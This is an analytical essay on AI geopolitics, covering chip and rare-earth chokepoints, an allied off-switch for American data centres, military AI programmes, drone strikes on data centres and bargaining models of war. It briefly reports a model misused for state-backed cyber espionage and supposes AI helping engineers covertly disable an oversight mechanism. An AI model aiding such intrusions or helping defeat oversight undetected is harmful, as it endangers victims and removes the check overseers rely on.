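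Several governments have aligned themselves with the United States, with or without such a bargain. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains in December 2025, and India joined in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates is hosting part of OpenAI's Stargate programme in Abu Dhabi, with American chips and under American conditions.

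How much access a country gains by aligning with the United States depends on what American officials think the AI race is for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes several competing ideas of what winning would mean. If officials expect AI to decide wars, they will guard their best systems closely, from third countries as well as from China. If they mainly want the world to run on American technology, they have a reason to share more freely. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies and middle powers as increasingly important customers and suppliers, and argues that the American chance to shape how AI spreads is narrow and probably shrinking. Alignment is therefore likely to work less well if AI becomes a decisive weapon, when allies would most want access, than while it is mainly a commercial product.

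Governments can use Chinese open-weight models without American permission. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on China's Qwen. China is also courting such users politically. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026) presents as a public good for global AI governance.

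But China may also restrict the AI technology it shares. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

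The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Still, the draft would require a licence for a foreign government to run a restricted model on its own servers, which would make it independent, but not for access that a Chinese company can switch off. A foreign government that plans to replace the models on its servers with better Chinese ones every few months now has to consider Beijing's licensing policy as well as Washington's.

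### How China has answered American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Critics have compared the policy with the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. China has responded mainly by funding its own chip industry, and in May 2024 it set up its third state semiconductor fund, with about $47 billion. It has also pushed buyers towards Chinese chips, for example by ordering state-funded data centres in 2025 to stop using foreign ones.

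That policy has continued even though Washington relaxed some of its controls. The H200 is now the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China wanted to build its own supply. Bessent thought the Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If that is right, Beijing is accepting weaker AI now so that Washington will have less power over it later. A government that planned to attack soon over AI would have less reason to do this.

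Chinese laboratories have rented advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

China has also retaliated directly by restricting exports of rare earth metals, which are used in motors, magnets and many weapons. It refines around nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks carmakers in several countries had to halt production lines. In July the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed on China in May. China announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

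DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* treats this suspension and the easing of American chip controls as parts of the same gradual retreat from confrontation. But the dispute has not ended. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that American officials were still trying in September 2026 to get rare earth shipments back to an appropriate level.

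### Testing the chokepoint argument

The rare earth dispute is the best evidence that a chokepoint can change American policy. China, whose AI industry is much weaker than America's, restricted rare earths that American factories needed, and Washington made concessions within months. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* recommends a version of this strategy, advising middle powers to find a sector that stands between AI progress and its effects in the world and to build their economic and foreign policy around it.

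Some middle powers already hold strong positions in the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Japanese companies supply nearly all of the light-sensitive chemicals used with ASML's most advanced machines.

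These positions differ in how quickly a threat would take effect. Washington switched off Fable in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, American data centres would be unaffected for a year or more, because new machines have to be installed in a factory before they can make chips. A Korean halt to memory exports would do damage within months, once Nvidia and its suppliers had used up their stocks. ASML could act faster by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep existing machines running, but most of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so this would hurt other middle powers first.

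A complete halt to new chip deliveries would seriously harm the United States if it lasted. Suppose American computing power doubles every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for newly sold chips. After a year without deliveries, the United States would have about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But it would still have nearly all the computing power it started with, far more than any middle power has. The threat of a halt is therefore a strong deterrent to a slow, deliberate policy of exclusion, but a weak one to a sudden cut-off during a crisis.

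Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to find alternatives. In 2010 China restricted rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan invested in an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut its reliance on Chinese supplies from around 90% to around 60% over the following decade, but it was still dependent enough for China to use this as leverage again in 2025. South Korea moved faster after Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals in 2019. It soon found other sources of one of them, hydrogen fluoride, though the finest light-sensitive chemicals were harder to replace.

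The chokepoint in lithography should last longer than the one in hydrogen fluoride, since ASML needed about two decades to turn the technology into a commercial product. Yet China had reportedly built its own prototype by the end of 2025, and American start-ups are trying other designs. If AI speeds up engineering as much as its developers expect, copying an ASML machine could take a few years instead of twenty. The main weakness in the Carnegie advice is that chokepoints are most valuable when AI progresses quickly, which is also when they may disappear fastest.

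A country that uses a chokepoint against the United States also risks retaliation. China could take that risk in the rare earth dispute because it has its own army and does not need American protection. The Netherlands is a NATO member, and its company ASML buys essential parts from the United States, including light sources from San Diego. The Dutch government already restricts ASML's exports on Washington's behalf. In 2019, under American pressure, it let lapse a licence to sell one of ASML's most advanced machines to a Chinese customer, and ASML has never shipped such a machine to China.

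On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China retaliated by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. European carmakers began to run short of simple parts, and the Dutch government suspended the takeover order in November. Because it backed down over parts worth a few cents each, it would need a great deal of allied support before it threatened the American AI industry.

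A country that controls a chokepoint in the AI supply chain can use it most credibly for limited aims. South Korea could reasonably ask for guaranteed access to American models as part of a long-term memory contract, and Washington might agree because the concession would be small. A threat to halt the American AI industry unless it shares everything is much less credible, because carrying it out would ruin the memory company that gives South Korea its leverage and might end the alliance with the United States.

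### An allied off switch for American data centres

All of these bargains face the same commitment problem, this time between allies, and Forethought takes it seriously. The United States needs its allies while it is still racing China. If it wins, and has superintelligence and perhaps 99% of the world's economic output, it may not need them at all, and nothing would then hold it to a promise made in 2026.

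As a remedy, Forethought proposes giving the allies the power to disable American data centres. Each chip could, for example, require a digital licence that expired every month and could be renewed only with signatures from, say, three of five allied governments. If Washington broke its promise to share, the allies would stop signing. In return for accepting this arrangement, the United States would get allied chips, machines and talent while the AI race was still undecided.

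The scheme's one real attraction is that it would not depend on American goodwill or on a supply chain that Washington might replace. It also resembles mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, except that here the owner would agree to the threat in advance.

The United States seems very unlikely to give Australia a veto over the computers that might eventually run its armed forces. In June 2026 the American government would not let an Australian use Fable until it had dealt with a jailbreak. It might accept such terms only if it feared losing to China and could not win without allied help.

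Security experts would also object, because Russian or Chinese hackers could try to steal any switch that Britain can use. It would be among the most valuable targets in the world. Requiring signatures from several governments would make theft harder, but then no single ally could act when its own access was at stake.

The threat would also not suit most disputes. An ally that shut down American data centres would lose the AI services its own hospitals and banks depended on, and would provoke a ferocious response. The threat might deter the United States from abandoning an ally completely, but no prime minister would use it over Australia receiving Fable instead of Mythos. American engineers could also remove the mechanism or replace the chips that contained it, and their AI might help them do so undetected.

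That last possibility could raise the risk of war. An ally that suspected Washington of secretly dismantling the switch would have a reason to use it immediately, in case it later stopped working. The switch is meant to solve a commitment problem, but it could then produce the same "better now than later" reasoning that drives preventive attacks.

### What the Shenzhen summit settled

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the annual meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne mentioned other safeguards but did not list them.

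On its face, this goes beyond the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the account comes from one side, in a television interview, and Bessent did not define a major operation or explain how either country could check the other. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, so both sides seem to accept the principle. At the same summit, Trump opposed any global rules for AI.

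The more practical step came in September, when the leaders met in Washington and agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Before Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks should include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel could be useful if an AI agent broke into another country's networks without orders and the victim mistook it for a deliberate attack.

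Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, in the first summit of all three leaders. In a joint declaration, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the declaration sets no date for the talks and contains no arms-control commitments. The other subjects Renshaw and Hunnicutt list are fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the immunity of state officials in international courts. They do not list AI, although Putin offered to cooperate on governing it (Xiong, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, 2026).

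Trump and Xi settled nothing on chips in Shenzhen. The new American curbs came out the same week, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute over them as unresolved. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the curbs to test it. If Chinese leaders fear falling permanently behind in AI, the meeting did little to ease that fear.

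Middle powers had no part in this. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the defence think tank RUSI told Renshaw and Hunnicutt. The agreement Bessent described would restrict very little of what even the great powers' armies now do with AI. A commander could still let AI find the targets and plan the attack, as long as a person gave the order.

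## What armed forces outside the United States have done

Armies already use AI to find targets. Software compares satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, suggests what to attack and sends the coordinates to a unit in range. A US Army corps told researchers at Georgetown University that about 20 people with such software could do work that took about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza. *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (Asia Times, 2026) reports that the US military used AI extensively in its attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

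A slower army facing one like this can lose the use of weapons it still owns. A gun crew that needs ten minutes to fire and drive away is fairly safe if the enemy takes twenty minutes to shoot back, but not if the enemy takes five.

Cheap drones threaten expensive equipment, and AI can help more of them hit their targets. Most attack drones in Ukraine have had a human pilot, and many miss because jamming cuts the radio link shortly before impact. A small on-board computer can recognise the target and steer the drone the rest of the way without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's drone programme, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. Suppose a drone costs $500 and 15% of them hit. Each hit then costs about $3,300. If a $100 computer raises the hit rate to 75%, each hit costs $800. A modern tank costs several million dollars. Large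 swarms that fight without pilots were still mostly a forecast in 2025. The swarms that Ukrainian units reported using at the time usually had fewer than ten drones.

AI has also carried out cyber operations, though the best public example is espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Forecasts that an AI attack will blind an air-defence network on the first night of a war have not yet come true.

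An army can also be vulnerable because an ally controls its software. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian units lost some of the data they used to aim long-range weapons. An army that had built its whole targeting system on an American AI model would lose more if the United States cut off access.

It is unclear whether all this favours strong states or weak ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against defence. It advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, local initiative and resilient networks. The report's forecasts are preliminary, but they are moderately good news for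 smaller armies, which can afford decoys and cheap drones.

### Military programmes and the weaknesses behind them

| State | Programme and money | Weakness it should offset |
|---|---|---|
| China | Defence budget of about $245 billion in 2025, up 7.2%; no published figure for AI | Inexperienced commanders; American submarines, aircraft and sensors |
| Russia | Separate drone forces, formed in 2025; about 13.5 trillion roubles for all defence that year | Heavy losses of soldiers and armour in Ukraine |
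| Britain | More than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due in 2027 | A very small army |
| France | A defence AI agency since 2024, with about €300 million a year | Dependence on American software |
| Germany | A first order of about €540 million for AI-guided strike drones, February 2026 | Thin forces on NATO's eastern border |
| India | About $12 million a year for defence AI since 2019; about $230 million of planned aid for drone makers | Larger Chinese forces; Pakistani drones |
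| Japan | ¥100 billion ($640 million) in the 2026 budget for Shield, a coastal defence system of drones due by March 2028 | Too few recruits to watch a long coastline |
| South Korea | 66.3 trillion won ($48 billion) proposed for all defence in 2026, up 8.2%, with more money for AI and drones | An army that shrank by a fifth in six years, to 450,000 |

The sums set aside for AI are small. India's AI fund is about 0.015% of its 2025 defence budget, and the French agency gets about 0.6% of the French defence budget. But armed forces also buy AI as part of ordinary equipment, such as missiles that recognise ships, so nobody has a reliable total for any country.

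China has planned for this longest. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in February 2025 the state arms company Norinco showed a self-driving military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's models. Part of the motive is that the Chinese army doubts its own officers. Its newspapers have complained for a decade about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make a decision, deploy troops or handle surprises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and Xi Jinping has recently removed many of its most senior generals. These weaknesses make software that recommends decisions attractive, but weak officers may also be the least able to notice when the software is wrong.

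Russia has had more practice, but with worse hardware. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a new Russian drone, the V2U, which can search for targets without an operator, and found an American Nvidia computer inside. Russia's progress in autonomous weapons therefore depends partly on smuggling chips from the United States, which is arming Ukraine.

AI has changed what these countries buy more than whether they arm. Japan and South Korea would be short of recruits even if no other country had AI. The threats that governments cite for these programmes are also mostly older than modern AI: Russia for the Europeans, North Korea for South Korea, and China for Japan.

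### Nuclear arsenals

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and at least 600 by January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Fear of American AI probably didn't cause this growth, because researchers found some 300 new missile silos in satellite images in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Chinese officials mostly complain about American missile defences, and some outside specialists think Xi simply believes a great power should have a large arsenal.

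In 2018 Vladimir Putin similarly presented two new Russian weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as answers to missile defence, after the United States had left the treaty that limited it. Russia tested both in October 2025. Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he did not cite AI as a reason for these weapons.

In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron said that France would increase its number of nuclear warheads, citing a more dangerous world and uncertainty about American protection. The same uncertainty is also behind most of the debate in states without nuclear weapons. Polish prime minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons because of Russia and a change in American policy. In South Korea, 76% of people surveyed by the Asan Institute in 2025 wanted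 the country to have its own nuclear weapons, mainly to counter North Korea. An official in the Japanese prime minister's office said in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons, but the government quickly repeated that it would not acquire them. AI barely features in any of these arguments.

AI could still affect the nuclear build-up indirectly. American missile defence will rely on AI to track incoming missiles, so China and Russia may be responding to AI when they say they are responding to interceptors. The June cut-off also gave American allies a little more reason to wonder what else Washington might withhold. For now, though, the build-up is poor evidence that falling behind in AI makes states more dangerous, because it would probably look much the same without AI. That could change if governments come to believe that AI can find and destroy their deterrents.

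### Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one can fail without interrupting service. The Iranian drones knocked out two of the three AWS zones in the UAE at once, as Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports. Banking, payments and food delivery stopped working for many customers. In addition to the damage from the explosions, power failed and the fire-suppression systems flooded some of the equipment.

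SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, reports further Iranian attacks on Amazon's Bahrain sites in March and April. It also cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

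Iran probably meant to hit the data centres in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls this highly likely, since Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is hard to miss. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets". Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, but it was the only site that no drone hit directly on 1 March. Iran may have claimed a near miss as a success.

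It is harder to say whether Iran was aiming at AI. Asia Times suggests that Iran may have wanted to disrupt systems its leaders believed were helping American forces choose targets. The US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Amazon runs its classified services for the US government from separate facilities in the United States, so the drones are unlikely to have slowed American targeting much.

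The results better fit a simpler motive, which is to show that fighting Iran is expensive. Iran would have had this motive even if the data centres had held only bank records. An expert quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reads the strikes this way. Egypt Independent makes the similar point that AI has become important to the Gulf economies and a drone is a cheap way to damage it.

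Iran's threat in April had more to do with AI. Its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the OpenAI project near Abu Dhabi, as a potential target and showed a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The $30 billion computing cluster will draw one gigawatt of power and is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. It is also near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

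The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the AI data center campus across the country. They are considering underground halls, interceptors against drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for military data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going ahead as planned.

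### Strikes on data centres in Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Ukraine then hit much bigger ones. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) lists five strikes:

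| Date in October | Place | Owner or user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex, Russia's largest technology company |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank |
| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network |

Yandex and Sberbank are also Russia's two leading AI developers. The sites hit in October held about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), and full repairs may take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. It had practised losing one of its six data centres, but not three in four days.

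Some evidence suggests that Ukraine was targeting Russian AI. Reuters reported in *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, published by KSL, that the strikes appeared to target Russia's hopes of catching up with the United States and China in AI. The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's supercomputers, two of them at Sasovo. Balakovo was due to get Russia's largest supercomputer in 2027.

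The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) adds that the Balakovo building was still under construction. Hitting an unfinished building does little to disrupt current banking, which may be why Sberbank reported no disruption, though a Russian military blogger had credited better protection. Ukraine may therefore have wanted to delay Sberbank's future use of the building.

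Zelensky described the first strike on a Yandex data centre as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, saying "We hit back." Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the strikes in a wider campaign against the Russian economy, which had already hit refineries and online retailers' warehouses. That campaign explains the strikes in Kaluga, Vladimir and St Petersburg better than a plan to stop Russian AI does.

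Ukraine also had little reason to fear a Russian lead in AI. Sberbank says Russian models are up to nine months behind the world's best, which probably understates the gap, because the companies' main supercomputers run on Nvidia chips from 2020. The strikes may do lasting damage, because sanctions make even old chips slow and expensive to replace. Neither company has said whether the drones damaged any supercomputers.

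The main motives were therefore most likely retaliation and economic damage, with AI as a reason for choosing Sasovo and Balakovo. AI did not cause the war, which began in 2022, but two governments have now shown that once they are fighting, they will treat the buildings that run AI as ordinary targets.

Ukraine suffered less from the loss of data centres partly because it had copied important data to servers in allied countries. Russian law, by contrast, requires companies to store data in Russia. It is sensible for a country to have domestic computing power in case the United States cuts off access, but keeping all its data and chips on its own territory makes them easier for an enemy to destroy.

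### The risk to data centres built abroad

The Gulf strikes also worry Americans because American companies plan to put some of their most advanced chips in the region. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four risks. Spies could steal a model or tamper with it. The host government could use its own laws to demand data. The United States could come to depend on the site, which would give the host leverage in a dispute. An enemy could also destroy the site. The paper does not play down these dangers, although Google's charitable arm funds the project and Google itself builds data centres abroad.

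Brookings thinks the location of a data centre should depend on the work it does. Data centres that answer users' questions work better near those users, which is a good reason to build some in the Gulf. Training a new model can happen almost anywhere, and a lost training site would be harder to replace. On that reasoning, American companies should keep the most valuable training at home and accept more risk with the rest. This is difficult because power grid connections in parts of the United States take years, and some states and counties are blocking new data centres.

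Data centres are easier to protect from espionage than from air attack. Lawfare recommends security standards for shared data centres in the United States, but US regulators have no authority over data centres abroad, such as one in Kuala Lumpur. A company using a shared site there would at least have to find out who the other tenants are. A contract with a host government cannot stop a drone attack, and Brookings doubts that bunkers and interceptors would reliably protect a site from repeated attacks by cheap drones.

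The risk of attacking a data centre also depends on where it is. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be in their home countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Bombing a data centre in Texas would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power, whereas one in Abu Dhabi is within range of Iranian drones and in a country without nuclear weapons. If American companies move a large share of frontier AI abroad, a rival that wants to slow the United States down will have targets it can hit at much lower risk.

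Another drawback, according to Brookings, is that the United States might have to promise to defend these sites. Such a promise could deter an attack, but it could also draw American forces into a regional war over a data center, as some people already fear Taiwan's chip factories might.

### Arming, hedging and accommodation

Arming is the most common military response. China and Russia are arming against the United States, while most American allies are arming with its help, and often with its AI. In 2025 NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, a version of the targeting software that American forces use, and Britain agreed to a partnership with Palantir that could be worth £750 million over five years. France also uses some American systems, but in January 2026 its defence ministry signed an agreement with Mistral, the French AI company, to have an alternative.

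The UAE has gone furthest in accommodating the United States. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned such investments into a loyalty test and then used the data centres for military work, which made them targets. The article overstates the role of data centres, since Iran also attacked Gulf states because they host American troops. But governments that accept American data centres in return for chips now have to budget for air defence too.

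None of these governments has attacked another because it was falling behind in AI. Iran came closest to threatening a frontier AI project, and did so after the United States had started bombing Iran. Their military buildup is a more plausible danger, though it depends on what they buy. Japan's coastal drones would be useful mainly against ships approaching Japan, so China has little reason to attack Japan to stop them. An AI system that could find every Chinese missile launcher would give China a much stronger reason to attack, and the data centre running it might look like any other from outside.

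## Models of why a shift in power can lead to war

Wars kill people and destroy much of what both sides wanted, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. A reason to attack is therefore not enough to explain a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements, and much of the formal theory of war since then builds on his answer.

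### The deal that should prevent a war

In Fearon's simplest example, two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to go to war, with a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each side on average. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war, so they should be able to settle somewhere between $31 and $69.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and war would harm A by a and B by b, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range is a + b wide, so a more harmful war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize, with side payments if necessary, and that their leaders are not risk-seeking.

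At any balance of power, there is a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If A has only a 10% chance of winning, it should expect a poor deal, but it would do even worse by fighting. On this theory, being behind in AI does not by itself cause war, even if a government deeply resents it.

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. They could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength. AI probably makes it harder for states to prove their strength. A government that wanted to prove it could break into a rival's air-defence network would have to reveal the vulnerability, which the rival could then fix.

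The commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything about each other.

### How a coming shift removes the deal

Suppose state A is growing stronger relative to state B. A would promise B a generous share for years to come to avoid being attacked while A is still weak, but B has no reason to believe the promise.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Fearon reads the 1991 Gulf War this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control of more of the world's oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on oil. A Chinese leader could likewise rule out an American invasion and still dread negotiating over Taiwan with a United States that had AGI.

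*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a shift in power must be to lead to war. To prevent war, the rising state can offer at most everything it has now, plus any part of the future prize that it won't be able to take back. This offer is too small if what the rising state could expect to gain from a war grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two states together would waste by fighting. A slow shift rarely meets that condition, because little changes in any one period.

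Powell showed that the same mechanism explains pre-emptive attacks. If whoever strikes first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time, each side can get $55 on average by striking, and no split of the $100 gives both of them that much. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war alone, but a smaller advantage still narrows the range of possible deals.

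States also bargain over things that make them stronger, such as high ground or AI chips. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weaker state may keep giving ground without a war. Powell found that this can break down when a single concession would shift the balance sharply, because the weaker state would lose too much by making it. With AI, nobody knows whether more computing power adds military strength gradually or produces a jump at some point, for example when AI can improve itself without human help.

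A rising state can reduce the danger of war by giving away some of its future strength. Fearon notes that when one European power gained territory in earlier centuries, the others expected compensating gains. The modern equivalent would be sharing chips or models with a worried rival, but American export controls restrict such sharing.

Powell also describes a path to war that needs no shift in power. If deterring a rival costs a lot every year, a state may prefer to fight one war that eliminates the rival and ends the expense. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war". That cost did not lead to war, but an AI arms race that took a growing share of national income would create the same incentive to fight.

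### A worked example

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today gets it in both. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, and war lowers its payoff by 0.1.

If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 in each of the two periods minus the cost of war, or 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow a war would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining state, so the rising state will offer it no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than 1.3, so the declining state attacks.

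War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If the declining state could keep 70% of the prize in both periods, it would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war gives them 1.3 and 0.5. But the rising state can't make a believable promise to accept 30% in the second period, when it will be able to take 90%.

Other numbers give other results:

| Chance of winning today and tomorrow | Periods | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best value of peace | Result |
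|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Peace |
| 0.7, then 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.2 from then on | 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | War |

In the second row, war causes heavy losses. The declining state's position still collapses, but it doesn't fight, because fighting now yields 0.4 and the rising state can offer it up to 1 today. Losses in a war between nuclear powers could be far higher than in this example.

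In the last two rows, an evenly matched state accepts a setback that it expects to last one period, but fighting becomes the better choice if the same setback lasts two. A Chinese government that expects to catch up in AI after a few bad years therefore has much less reason to attack than one that expects never to catch up.

A country with almost no chance of winning, such as the Philippines against the United States, would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, whether now or later.

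### Doubt about the shift

So far the declining state has known that its position will get worse. Suppose instead that, in the first case, the shift comes with probability s and the balance otherwise stays at 0.7. If the shift doesn't come, a war tomorrow would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the declining state, so it can expect at least that much from peace. The best peaceful outcome is now worth 1 + 0.1s + 0.6(1 − s) = 1.6 − 0.5s. Fighting is still worth 1.3, so war follows only if s exceeds 0.6.

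A higher cost of war raises that threshold. At a cost of 0.3, the declining state attacks only if s exceeds 0.75. At 0.4 or more, it doesn't attack even if the shift is certain.

A state's choice depends on how likely its leaders think AGI is. Two governments with identical armies and intelligence reports could make opposite choices because one expects AGI and the other thinks it is hype.

Leaders who believe AGI is coming may still keep the peace, because the balance shifts only if AGI arrives soon, the rival gets it first, and it changes the military balance by as much as they fear. If they give each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, s is about 51% and they keep the peace. If they give each step 85%, a difference no intelligence agency can detect on questions like these, s is about 61% and they attack.

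In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, Fearon himself argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country a sudden leap in military power over a state with well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, the shift in power between the United States and China would be small, and his model predicts peace. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival will soon be safe from nuclear retaliation has the same motive to attack as if the belief were true.

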